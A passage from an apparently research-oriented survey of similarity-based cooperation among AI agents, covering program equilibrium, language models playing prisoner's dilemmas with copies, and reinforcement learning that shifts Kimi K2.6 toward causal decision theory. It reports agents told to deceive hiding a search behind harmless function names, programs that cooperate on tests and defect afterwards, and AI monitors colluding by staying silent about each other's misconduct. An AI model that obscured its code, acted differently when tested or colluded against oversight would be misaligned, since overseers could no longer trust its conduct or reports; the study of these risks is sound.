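Learning algorithms may fail to find an equilibrium that exists. To test this, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues built a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating is a complicated task. Each neural network has to produce a list of numbers in response to another list. One target function represents cooperation and another represents defection. A network's payoff depends on how close its outputs are to the defection target and how close the other network's outputs are to the cooperation target. Each network gets −1 if both cooperate and −5 if both defect. Both networks receive the average distance between their outputs, plus noise.

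The two networks took turns adjusting to each other to raise their own payoffs. When both started out random, they generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26 over 26 runs. Cooperating only with similar policies raises a network's payoff when the other network already does the same, but a random network doesn't.

The researchers therefore pretrained each network separately to earn as much as possible against a copy of itself and against a randomly generated network. This taught the network to cooperate when the difference was small and to move towards defection as the difference grew. When pretrained networks trained against each other, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was −2.77, a little over halfway from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. The two players' payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average, which fits the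 theorem about equal payoffs.

These results show that cooperation based on similarity can survive training in which each network is trained only to increase its own payoff. The networks cooperated almost fully after pretraining and lost some of that cooperation in the later phase. But the pretraining taught cooperation directly, so the results don't show that it would arise without help. Pretraining against random networks may also be poor preparation for an opponent that has learned to defect. LOLA, a method in which each learner's update accounts for its effect on the other's learning, also sometimes led to cooperation, but less reliably than the pretraining did.

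### What the signal has to pick up

In a difference game, developers can affect the measured difference between their agents only by changing the agents' policies. In practice, a developer might want an agent to look similar to others while it defects, so the measurement needs independent confirmation. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues suggest using a trusted mediator, or evidence that the same code base produced both policies.

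Even an accurate report about another agent can be easy to exploit if it measures the wrong thing. Oesterheld told Filan about an early programming tournament in which many entries decided whether to cooperate by looking for certain words in the opponent's code. As he remembers it, the winning program contained those words and defected anyway.

Duclaux and colleagues proved a general version of this point, using what they call *undetectable deviations*. A developer has these if, for any program it might submit, any signal that program might receive and any action, there is another program that looks the same to the co-player and takes that action on receiving that signal. If both developers have undetectable deviations, the equilibria in which nobody randomises lead to the same outcomes as those of the original game. In the running game, this leaves only mutual defection, however much the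 signal reveals about other features of the programs.

Their example is an agent that others can observe only on test inputs. If the agent can tell a test from the real interaction, its developer can make it cooperate in the test and defect afterwards. The same reasoning applies to a similarity score based on benchmark answers, which Kundu and colleagues gave to language models in some of their experiments. A developer could leave a model's benchmark answers unchanged while making it defect in the game. Affonso found that capability scores do not reveal how cooperative a model is, which suggests that benchmark answers and conduct in the game can indeed vary separately. The score could still be evidence of what a co-player will do, but it would not deter a developer from changing the agent's conduct.

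The signal must also react strongly enough. Suppose that in the threshold example it registers only a fraction s of the gap between the thresholds. Starting from (1, 1), a small cut of d lowers the agent's own cooperation by (1 + s)d and the co-player's by sd, so in the running game the agent gains

(1 + s)d − 2sd = (1 − s)d.

An agent gains from the cut whenever s is below 1. If cooperating gave the co-player 3 points, a signal that registered half the gap would be enough to remove that gain, and with a larger benefit an even cruder signal would be enough.

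Duclaux and colleagues also simulated eight fixed programs playing a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 3. Each program saw a signal that made some identities of its opponent more likely than others, and cooperated if it assigned enough probability to opponents it would cooperate with when fully informed. When the required probability was 0.8 and the signal reflected how the programs behave, every equilibrium was mutual defection if the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared. The simulation also modeled populations in which higher-scoring programs became more common, and at 48% all of them reached full cooperation. The signal needed to remove only 14% of the uncertainty when the required probability was 0.5, but all of it when the required probability was 1.

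These percentages depend on the eight programs in the simulation. Developers could not add a program designed to resemble a cooperative one, so the signal was harder to fake than it would be in practice. The results of a few pairings also depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. Under the alternative assumption about that problem, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no single cut-off.

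In Duclaux and colleagues' main application, this cooperation is harmful. If one AI agent is supposed to report another's misconduct, both may do better by staying silent, and their cooperation then amounts to collusion. A developer would then want to limit what the agents can learn about each other.

### Language models as readers of code

Language models can read another agent's code without a formal proof or an exact simulation, though they may misjudge it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes a practical form of program equilibrium in which language models act as "approximate interpreters" of one another's policies.

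Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well models predict what code will do. They showed models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model tested, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and revealing strategy names, and 84% of the time after they replaced nearly every name in the code with a meaningless string. Programs that involve chance were harder to predict. Predicting how a program will play against a single simple opponent is easier than predicting what it will do when it is also reading the model's own code.

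In another experiment, Kimi K2 wrote programs for both players and could revise them over ten rounds after seeing the opponent's previous code. The programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first round and much less afterwards. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler and relied more on the opponent's past moves, much as tit-for-tat does. Some agents were told to deceive where it helped them. In a different game, about collecting coins, one such agent planned to hide a look-ahead search from casual readers by giving its functions harmless names. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents overall, but the plan illustrates why agents can't automatically trust code just because they can read it.

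Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, without requiring an exact match. In ten matches between independently written programs, 85.5% of moves were cooperative. However, each match lasted 20 rounds, and the researchers suggested tit-for-tat in the instructions as a fallback when the code comparison was inconclusive. The programs cooperated in 305 of the 306 cases where both had cooperated in the previous round, as tit-for-tat would without comparing any code. A one-shot game would better test whether the similarity check itself produces cooperation.

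## What do language models do when they face a copy or a similar model?

Two language-model agents will seldom read each other's code. More often, each will know only that the other runs the same model or that the two gave similar answers on some test. To measure what models do with such information, Kundu and colleagues told nine language models how similar their co-player was, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and had them play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

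The payoffs were those of the running game with one point added to each, which doesn't affect the choice. The final prompt told the model to maximise its own points, gave it a similarity score, and explained that this was how alike the two agents "reason and come to conclusions" about the same strategic problem. It added that the co-player saw the same score and was independently maximising its own points. An earlier prompt had said only "you are X% similar to your opponent", which models had understood in at least three incompatible ways. The scores at this stage were not based on any measurement. Each model wrote out its reasoning and then gave a probability for each action, and the researchers repeated every decision ten times.

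When the prompt did not mention similarity, eight of the nine models defected essentially every time. The exception, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, mixed the two actions in every condition. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that recent models defect in one-shot dilemmas, regardless of their size or whether they reason before answering. Some models in Affonso's study cooperated far more often. The instruction to maximise one's own points may explain part of the gap, though the studies also tested different models.

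Adding a similarity score changed most models' choices:

| Model | Cooperation as the score rises from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | None at first, then a sharp switch to full cooperation |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | None at first, then a gradual rise to full cooperation |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | None at first, full cooperation by the end |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% when the score is 80%, then falls back to 0% |
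| GPT-5.4 mini | None at any score |
| GPT-4o | Mixed at every score, rising slowly |

The six models in the first three rows all reached full cooperation between scores of 60% and 80%. With ten samples, a cooperation rate near 50% has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so the switching points are approximate. But chance cannot explain why, at a score of 100%, six models always cooperated and GPT-5.4 mini never did.

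### What the models take the score to mean

Many of the models treated the score, s, as the probability that the co-player would make the same choice as they did. They still had to assume something about what the co-player would do otherwise, and the answer depends on this assumption.

- **Otherwise the co-player defects,** as an independent rational player would. Then q_C is s and q_D is 0, so cooperating pays when s is above 50%.
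- **Otherwise the co-player does the opposite.** Then q_C is s and q_D is 1 − s. The difference is 2s − 1, so cooperating pays only when s is above 75%.

At a score of 60%, the expected value of cooperating is 0.2 whether a model assumes defection or the opposite of its own choice. The expected value of defecting is 0 under the first assumption and 0.8 under the second. Kundu and colleagues found that most models assumed defection, and only a few samples assumed the opposite choice.

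The models' responses to other payoffs support this. In two variations, cooperating still meant giving up 1 point, but the co-player gained 5 or 10 points instead of 2. If the co-player otherwise defects, the threshold drops to 20% and 10% respectively. If it otherwise does the opposite, the threshold drops only to 60% and 55%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost all the time once the score reached somewhere between 10% and 30%, so they can't have been assuming that the co-player would otherwise do the opposite. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 doesn't change the threshold, and it made no real difference to the models' choices either.

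This is the best evidence that some models calculate how much they gain from the correlation. A model that just became more cooperative when it saw a high percentage would have no reason to cooperate at a lower one when cooperation became more productive. More reasoning also brought Gemini closer to the calculated answer. At its highest reasoning setting, it defected below 50%, cooperated above 50% and was split between the two at 50%. At the low setting, which Kundu and colleagues used for the main experiment, the shift from defecting to cooperating was spread over several scores.

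When the prompt ranked the outcomes without giving payoffs, it didn't contain the numbers needed to calculate a threshold. The models made up payoffs that fitted the ranking, usually the standard ones, and calculated a threshold from those, but they cooperated much less than before at intermediate scores.

GPT-5.4 mini reasoned differently. In one sample at a score of 100%, it compared the payoffs within each column of the table, concluded that defection dominates, and added that both players would defect because both reason the same way. A causal decision theorist would accept this argument, and GPT-5.4 mini applied it at every score.

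Claude Haiku 4.5 often cooperated with a near-copy but always defected against an exact copy. At a score of 80%, it argued from dominance and defected in one sample, but compared conditional payoffs and cooperated in another. At 100%, it argued in one sample that an identical reasoner would also see that defection dominates. CDT recommends defecting at both scores and EDT recommends cooperating at both, so neither theory explains this pattern.

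Kundu and colleagues also had another language model check the written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Every model, in every setting, gave considerable weight to its own payoff, and the models hardly ever mentioned the players' combined payoff. As the score rose, the models argued more often that players in the same position would reach the same decision, in up to 96% of samples. So the models seem to have cooperated mainly because they expected to earn more that way. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its answer, but here it is consistent with how the models responded to the changed payoffs.

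### Other wordings and other games

Telling a model that its co-player is "30% different" gives it the same information as "70% similar". Gemini and GPT-5.4 mini behaved much the same under either wording, and DeepSeek cooperated slightly less when the prompt used differences. Gemma stopped cooperating unless the difference was 0%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 defected at every score. An expected-payoff calculation gives the same result under either wording, so Gemma's and Claude's choices depend on the wording as well as the number.

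Adding a third player also made cooperation rarer. Kundu and colleagues used the three-player public goods game from the section on equilibria, in which the pot grows by half and the threshold is still 50%. Gemini contributed at high rates when the score was 60% or higher. DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Gemma contributed only when the score was 100%. Claude stopped contributing entirely.

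Kundu and colleagues suggest that larger groups are harder because, at a score of 50%, both of the other players join in only 25% of the time. But each contribution returns half a point to every player, so a contributor's expected payoff depends on how many others join in on average, not on whether both do. At a score of 80%, that average is 1.6, and contributing gains 0.5 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.3 points. DeepSeek and Gemma usually didn't contribute in this case, although they had acted on the same kind of calculation with two players.

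In two other games, low similarity scores had more effect than high ones. Most models often chose stag in the Stag Hunt without any score, since both players hunting stag is already an equilibrium, but low scores made them choose it less often. In Chicken, most models swerved 90% of the time without a score, as in the Nash equilibrium, and almost any score made most of them swerve every time. But at a score of 0%, Gemini swerved only 70% of the time and Gemma never swerved, on the grounds that a driver completely unlike its co-player can safely go straight.

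In that argument, a score of 0% means that the co-player will do the opposite, but in Kundu and colleagues' own theory it means that the two choices are independent. The argument is also dangerous, because two instances of Gemma that both received a false score of 0% would both go straight and crash.

### Scores from exams, personality tests and dice

A similarity score is a reason to cooperate only if it is evidence about the choice at hand. To test whether models check this, Kundu and colleagues repeated the experiment with five of them (Gemini, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku, DeepSeek and Gemma) and told them where the score supposedly came from. Seven of the claimed sources were published benchmarks, including expert exam questions, moral dilemmas, a personality test and a career-interest questionnaire with items such as driving a bus. The researchers wrote three more benchmarks themselves.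 One recorded how each model played this same game at different similarity scores. The other two compared random sequences of coin tosses or die rolls that an outside process had generated and assigned to the agents.

The prompt described the benchmark, gave examples and told the model to think hard about how important the benchmark was. It also stated how often two random sequences would match, which is about half the time for coins and a sixth of the time for dice. The models still mostly behaved as they had when the score had no stated source, though they began cooperating at slightly lower scores when those came from decision-theory questions, the game itself or the expert exam. The exception was Claude Haiku 4.5, which no longer went back to defecting at the highest scores when the benchmark was named.

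Gemini and Claude cooperated even when the scores came from coin flips and dice rolls. Only DeepSeek and Gemma identified these scores as noise, but when the random sequences matched perfectly, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. Kundu and colleagues compare this to superstition, and note that people are also more helpful to strangers who share their birthday.

Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when the prompt said only that a similarity score existed but was not available. They may have inferred that nobody would mention similarity unless it were relevant. That inference would be reasonable in an ordinary conversation, but other agents could easily exploit it in a market where they choose what to mention.

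In Kundu and colleagues' results, several models calculate competently with a score once they have one, but they seldom check whether it is related to the co-player's decision. In the terms used earlier, they treat the score as an estimate of q_C − q_D, whatever it actually measures.

### What the scores earned

The five models then played one another with similarity scores computed from their real answers to 150 questions from each of four benchmarks. Kundu and colleagues computed similarity both by counting how often two models gave the same answer and by asking each model to judge how similar another model was to itself. The judging model did not see its own answers or know that it would later receive the score.

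Nearly all the scores were between 62% and 99%. The exception was the share of matching answers on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions on which the models often disagreed. Even on this exam, the models rated one another as highly similar. They gave lower ratings when they saw only another model's answers, without its reasoning. Perhaps one model's step-by-step explanation looks familiar to another even when their answers differ.

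The table gives the average payoffs in points of the running game, where mutual defection earns 0 and mutual cooperation earns 1.

| Source of the score | Matching answers | Judged from answers and reasoning | Judged from answers | Judged from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-theory questions | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Personality test | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Moral dilemmas | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
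| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.57 |

Each act of cooperation raises the total payoff by 1, so the average payoff equals the share of choices that were cooperative. The highest figure, 0.80, is the average these five models would get if four always cooperated and GPT-5.4 mini never did.

In that case, if each model met all five, itself included, GPT-5.4 mini would average 1.6 points and the others 0.6. A high score based on moral dilemmas or personality does not show that a co-player will cooperate, and models that rely on such a score end up with fewer points because of the one that doesn't.

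How do these results compare with other ways of getting language models to cooperate? In the CoopEval experiments, Tewolde and colleagues gave six models four kinds of help:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again and remember what happened.
- **Reputation:** players change partners but see how each new partner has behaved.
- **Mediation:** players may hand their decision to a third party, whose choice depends on who else has done so.
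- **Contracts:** players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

Tewolde and colleagues proved that each of these can, in theory, support any outcome that all players prefer to a Nash equilibrium of the original game. In practice they differed widely. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* gives averages over four dilemmas, on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates).

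| Mechanism | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| Reputation, with the histories of past partners as well | 0.23 |
| Reputation, with the partner's own recent history | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.80 |

Based on these figures, Kundu and colleagues put scores from matching answers on the personality test or the moral dilemmas in second place, just above mediation. Scores that the models judged themselves rank anywhere from first to fourth, depending on the benchmark and what the judging model saw.

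The comparison probably makes similarity scores look too good. Their averages come only from the two-player prisoner's dilemma, while the other mechanisms' averages also include harder games, such as a three-player public goods game. Similarity scores worked worst in that game. Kundu and colleagues call the comparison rough, and the two studies did not use the same models.

Mechanisms can also differ in how well they work under competition. Tewolde describes a simulation in which models that earned more became more common. Scores rose to at least 0.99 under repetition, mediation and contracts, and fell to 0.02 with no mechanism. Similarity scores might well do badly in such a test, because a model that ignores the score and defects would earn the most and spread, whereas a contract can penalize a defector for the harm it does.

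### Similarity inferred from past play

An agent that has watched its co-player act can judge for itself how similar they are. In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), agents built on foundation models (large models trained on broad data, such as language models) planned their moves in simple social dilemmas. They consistently settled into stable cooperation, although standard game theory predicts mutual defection.

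Meulemans and colleagues explain this with the embedded Bayesian agents described earlier. Once past play suggests that the co-player is similar to itself, such an agent treats its own plan to cooperate as evidence that the co-player will cooperate too.

Kundu and colleagues point out that their own agents saw only one number and so could not form a richer picture of the co-player, whereas the agents in Meulemans and colleagues' experiments saw full histories when they chose. Those histories covered either the agents' earlier games against each other or games that each had played separately against the same third parties.

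A history of direct play shows how alike two agents are, but it also shows whether the other agent returns favours, which gives an ordinary causal reason to cooperate if they will meet again. Histories of separate games against third parties largely avoid this problem, because neither agent has yet responded to the other, but they still show how cooperative the co-player tends to be as well as how similar it is. A single similarity score leaves out this extra information, but the agent has to trust that the score is accurate.

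The agents also reached their decisions differently. An agent that plans by predicting what will follow each of its possible actions, and then takes the action with the best prediction, uses conditional probabilities, as EDT recommends. It therefore takes the correlation into account without needing an argument for doing so. The models in Kundu and colleagues' experiments reasoned in words before deciding, and could use the dominance argument. This may be why the planning agents cooperated consistently while the behaviour of the models that received a score varied widely.

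### The same name or the same reasoning?

The co-player's name is a simpler signal than a score or a history. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) told models that they were playing either "another AI agent" or a model with their own name. In each of 20 rounds, each player received 10 points and could put any number of them into a pot, which grew by 60% before the players split it equally. With two players, each contributed point lowers the giver's total by 0.2 and raises the other player's by 0.8, so contributing is justified if q_C exceeds q_D by more than 0.25.

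In the first two experiments, GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3, so no model was actually playing itself. Each prompt also told the model to put the common good first, told it to put its own payoff first, or gave neither instruction.

In the first experiment, when both players had selfish instructions, models contributed 2.0 to 3.3 points more per round on average if they saw their own name. When both had instructions to seek the common good, seeing their own name led models to contribute 0.4 to 2.8 points less. With neutral instructions on both sides, the difference was at most about half a point.

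These effects depended heavily on the set-up. In the second experiment, Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the rules and the opponent's name every round, and no longer asked for reasoning. The effect nearly disappeared for the pairings above, although they describe it as slightly less pronounced. With selfish instructions on both sides, the average differences now ranged from 0.6 points less to 0.5 points more.

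The constant reminders may have caused some of the original effect. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 complained that it had received "the SEVENTH reminder" of the rules and its opponent's name. In another, it inferred from the name "Claude Sonnet 4" that it was playing another AI, but didn't mention that the name was its own. A model can tell from its opponent's name that it faces a copy only if it can recognize the name as its own.

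In the third experiment, four instances of one model really did play together. When told to seek the common good, Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points *more* if it saw its own name, the reverse of the first experiment. When told to be selfish, Qwen3 also contributed more, while Llama 4 started defecting earlier. GPT-4o showed no significant difference. It is hard to find a consistent attitude to copies in these results. Repeated play also makes them harder to interpret, because a player may contribute early just to encourage others to contribute later.

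In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel tested the effects of identity and correlation separately. Across seven leading models and more than 200,000 decisions, they varied whether the co-player was the same model and whether it would reach the same conclusion. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose decisions were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy, so their apparent favouritism towards copies came from the expected correlation.

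EDT would also treat the two co-players alike. The result is also compatible with the cooperation of the models that cooperated because of dice. A model has to judge evidence when it is given a benchmark score, but not when it is told outright that its co-player will reach the same conclusion. Current models seem much better at using a correlation than at working out whether one exists.

### Do stated views predict play?

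Researchers have also asked models directly about Newcomb's problem and similar problems. In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and colleagues published a benchmark of such questions. Some test understanding and have a right answer. In one, Alice is about to face a Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, and the model has to work out whether she should buy and wear a sleep mask. Others ask for an opinion, such as whether an agent should cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma.

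More capable models tend to favour the evidential answer. Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues first reported this trend, and Kundu and colleagues note that Anthropic found it again when evaluating Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic also reports it in the model card for the later Claude Fable 5. The trend is almost perfectly regular across Anthropic's models and much less regular across OpenAI's, and nobody has established why.

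The label "evidential" is imprecise here because FDT and EDT give the same answer to most of the questions. When asked directly which theory they prefer, models typically choose FDT or a similar theory over EDT.

Emery Cooper looked at the questions on which Claude Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT. Excluding those that also depend on something other than decision theory, 17 remained. EDT and FDT give the same answer on 13 of these, so a preference for FDT does not explain most of the exceptions. One of the 13 resembles the smoking lesion problem. EDT with the tickle defence and FDT both recommend the equivalent of smoking, but Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of abstaining. It counted a correlation that it should ignore under both theories, much as other models did with the coins and dice.

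Such a benchmark can easily mislead, as the questions that Cooper set aside show. In one, an AI assistant notices that a programmer's new agent will learn to follow CDT instead of EDT, and the model has to say whether the assistant must warn her. Opus 4.7 answered no all four times, which counts as favoring CDT. But someone who preferred EDT could easily give the same answer, because the answer also depends on what an assistant owes its user.

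Models can also defer to others' opinions when they state their views. In an informal test, Claude Fable 5 took both boxes in Newcomb's problem by default, but took one when the prompt told it to ignore what most philosophers think and consider its own position.

Models' stated views are broadly consistent with how they play games, since recent models tend to favour evidential answers and most of those that Kundu and colleagues tested cooperated at high similarity scores. However, Opus 4.7 and Fable 5, whose attitudes have been published, are large, expensive models, while the game results come mostly from cheaper ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini. One model's opinions aren't enough to infer how another will play, even when the same company made both.

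Kundu and colleagues' own data give some reason for doubt. Their five models gave the same answer to at least 62% of the decision-theory questions, well above the 34% expected from random answers. Yet in the game with a score of 100%, Gemini always cooperated and GPT-5.4 mini never did. Some of the agreement on the questions must come from those with a right answer, so it does not show that the two models hold the same opinions. A proper test would compare each model's answers to the opinion questions with its own choices against a copy.

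A model's past play may be a better guide to what it will do. Za and colleagues developed a method that forecasts a model's behaviour from how it acted in 5 to 10 other scenarios. On average, the forecasts accounted for about half of the variation in the models' behaviour, and for 70% in the most predictable model or setting.

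## How does training change whether a model counts the correlation?

Nobody has established why one model cooperates with its copy while another defects, but training is an obvious possible explanation. In reinforcement learning, a model answers a prompt many times, a program scores the answers, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. In a game, the score also depends on another player's move. If that player is another instance of the model in training, the usual method trains the model to defect, even though every instance would score higher if they all cooperated.

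### Scoring one answer at a time

Suppose a developer trains a model on the running game by drawing N answers to one prompt and scoring each by its average payoff against the other N − 1. If k of the answers cooperate, a defector faces k cooperators, while a cooperator faces only k − 1, because it doesn't play itself. Their scores are:

- **Defector:** 2k/(N − 1)
- **Cooperator:** [(k − 1) − (N − k)]/(N − 1) = (2k − N − 1)/(N − 1)

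The defector therefore scores more by

**(N + 1)/(N − 1) = 1 + 2/(N − 1).**

This lead doesn't depend on k. One point of it is what a cooperator gives up by cooperating. The rest arises because a defector has one more cooperator among its N − 1 opponents than a cooperator does, and meeting a cooperator instead of a defector is worth 2 points. An August 2026 research note, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, proves that cooperators never come out ahead under this scoring, whatever the exact payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma.

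GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common family of methods, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and reinforces the answer according to the difference. In the running game, that average is k/N. If 12 of 16 answers cooperate, the average is 0.75, each defector scores 1.6, and each cooperator scores about 0.47. The update makes defection more likely, so the next group tends to have fewer cooperators and a lower average. If all 16 answers cooperate or all 16 defect, every answer scores the average and the update changes nothing.

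The raw scores favour defection by the same margin, so subtracting the average doesn't cause the problem. It only removes noise. Pairing the answers at random would also give the same result on average, but less reliably. For example, in a group of four with two cooperators, one of the three possible pairings puts the cooperators together and the defectors together, and the update then reinforces cooperation.

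Now consider the policy that produces all these answers. If it cooperates with probability p, and two instances sample independently, each instance's expected payoff is

p² × 1 + p(1 − p) × (−1) + (1 − p)p × 2 = p.

The policy earns 1 if it always cooperates and 0 if it always defects, so training moves it steadily towards a lower payoff.

If the scored player cooperates with probability p and its co-player with probability q, the scored player's expected payoff is 2q − p. Raising p alone by a small amount lowers this payoff by that amount, and raising q by the same amount increases it by twice as much. When both players run the same policy, p and q rise together, so the payoff increases overall. But the update credits each answer only with the effect of its own move, so it includes the loss from raising p but not the gain from raising q.

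Training could discourage an EDT agent's answer even if the agent reasoned correctly from its uncertainty about how often it cooperates. The training program compares answers drawn at one fixed rate of cooperation, so the correlation disappears, much as it did for the developer who had logged 1,000 runs.

Against any fixed opponent, the final policy scores higher than the original one, since 2q − p rises as p falls. The training method isn't designed to improve a policy whose opponent changes along with it. Some readers of the research note thought the method must be broken because its average score falls, while others replied that it works as intended.

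### Crediting both players

The simplest fix is to reward both answers with the pair's total payoff. Each act of cooperation adds 1 to that total, so training now reinforces cooperation. According to a reply to the note's readers, AI companies probably already use a team score like this when they train a model to work with subagents, which are other instances that each handle part of a task.

However, a model can learn to cooperate from joint scores without learning to count the correlation. As with copies that share a goal, CDT is enough for cooperation in the running game but not always in the Stag Hunt. Suppose the shared policy hunts stag with probability p, and the payoffs are as before (5 each for a joint stag, 3 for a hare).

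| Scoring | Stag scores | Hare scores | Training favours stag when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each player's own payoff | 5p | 3 | p is above 0.6 |
| The pair's total | 3 + 7p | 6 − 3p | p is above 0.3 |

Joint scoring makes the better outcome easier to reach, but a model that starts out hunting stag 20% of the time will still learn to hunt hare. An EDT agent would choose stag regardless of that starting rate if it were sure its copy would make the same choice.

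Developers could also score whole sets of weights instead of individual answers. A method called evolution strategies makes many slightly altered versions of a model, tests each one, and moves the weights towards the alterations that scored best. If both players in a test run the same altered version, a version that cooperates with probability p averages a score of p, so training favours more cooperative versions.

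Altering the weights is not enough if the update still credits individual answers. Suppose half the altered versions cooperate 60% of the time and half 40%, and each plays only against itself. An answer is slight evidence about the co-player's answer, but q_C − q_D is only 0.04, well below the 0.5 needed for cooperation in the running game. The versions would have to differ about as much as the friendly and hostile models in the first section before cooperative answers scored higher on average than defecting ones.

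### Kimi K2.6 learns to defect

The researchers behind the note trained a large language model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, on games against itself to see what would happen. They used 32 prompts and drew 16 answers to each at every step, scoring the answers against one another as described above. They trained a small set of added weights and stopped after 70 steps, when the model's behaviour had settled.

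Every prompt described a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against another instance of the model with the same weights and prompt. In half of them, the payoff for defecting alone was 10 points instead of 2. The stories varied widely. In one, two market stallholders each decide whether to hold or cut their prices. In another, the model writes a haiku, which counts as cooperating if it mentions a river. None of the prompts contained words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" or "twin", but Kimi reliably recognised the game.

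The researchers published sample answers to the market-stall prompt from three stages of training. At steps 1 and 35, Kimi considered the dominance argument but rejected it because the other vendor would reach whatever conclusion Kimi reached, and it held its price. At step 70, Kimi accepted the argument, added that an identical instance would accept it too, and slashed its price. GPT-5.4 mini reasoned similarly in Kundu and colleagues' experiments.

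Kimi learned to defect, as expected from the arithmetic, and its stated opinions changed too. When asked which decision theory is correct, it was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT after training as before, based on 1,000 samples. On the attitude questions in the benchmark by Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. The table shows three more questions.

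| Kimi's answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| The forum LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that game | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Prefers CDT to EDT, when told that LessWrong users favour one-boxing | 11.8% | 25.4% |

Kimi had learned more than a memorised response to one game. Only 3 of the 24 answers that moved towards CDT were about prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Another 7 involved predictors, 8 involved several parties, 3 were about stag hunts, and 3 were abstract. Kimi also retained its knowledge of the subject, still answering almost 90% of the benchmark's factual questions correctly.

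But Kimi's new opinion was far from firm. Most LessWrong users recommend cooperating in this game, so anyone who thinks cooperation is irrational should also think that those users recommend something irrational. Kimi answered that cooperation is irrational 18 times out of 20, but never that LessWrong users recommend something irrational. When the question mentioned the forum, Kimi's reasoning usually concluded that cooperation is rational. Training seems to have changed which arguments come up first in Kimi's reasoning, rather than leading it to adopt a theory.

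The game in the prompt also differs from the one that training rewards. In a group of two answers, once the program subtracts the average, two cooperators each get 0 and so do two defectors, while a lone defector gets +1.5 and the cooperator gets −1.5. A model that understood this and wanted training to reinforce its answer would have no reason to cooperate under any of the theories, because mutual cooperation is worth no more than mutual defection. One reader of the note argued that even FDT ought to recommend defection here. The change in Kimi's behaviour therefore doesn't show that it adopted causal reasoning, and the change in its opinions is better evidence.

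The researchers present their result as a demonstration that the effect is possible. They designed the environment to make the effect easy to observe, and they think it very unlikely that any company trains a commercial model on such direct equivalents of the twin prisoner's dilemma. Ordinary multi-agent training might push towards CDT much more weakly and noisily, but there might also be far more of it. The researchers have no good estimate of how large the effect would be, and they note that later training for other attitudes might easily override it.

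### Learners that face their own policy

The theory behind this experiment comes from *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021), which studied learners whose rewards depend on their policy as well as on the action they take. One example is a self-driving car. On any one day, driving carefully prevents accidents and adds little time to the journey. But once other drivers know that this type of car is always careful, they cut in front of it, and its journeys take longer. An experiment that varied the car's style at random from day to day would miss this delay, because the other drivers would not know which style to expect.

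The learners in the study are value-based, meaning they estimate what each action earns and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate, like the price-setting Q-learners in an earlier section. Bell and colleagues worked through a version of Newcomb's problem in which the opaque box contains either 10 or nothing and the other box always contains 5. The predictor knows the probability p that the learner will take only the opaque box, and fills that box with probability p.

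| Probability of one-boxing | Average from one box | Average from both boxes | Average for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

For any p, taking one box earns 10p on average and taking both earns 10p + 5. Because taking both always earns 5 more, the learner does it more often, and the predictor then fills the opaque box less often. The policy as a whole earns 5 + 5p on average, so the learner ends up with 5 when it could have had 10. As in the running game, the learner correctly measures what each action earns under its current policy, but not what it would earn by changing the policy.

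Bell and colleagues proved that if such a learner settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable, meaning that no other action looks better once the learner is following it. The theorem assumes that the learner's estimates become accurate and that the learner eventually takes the action with the highest estimate almost always. In a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when both players using it is a Nash equilibrium. In the running game, only constant defection is ratifiable.

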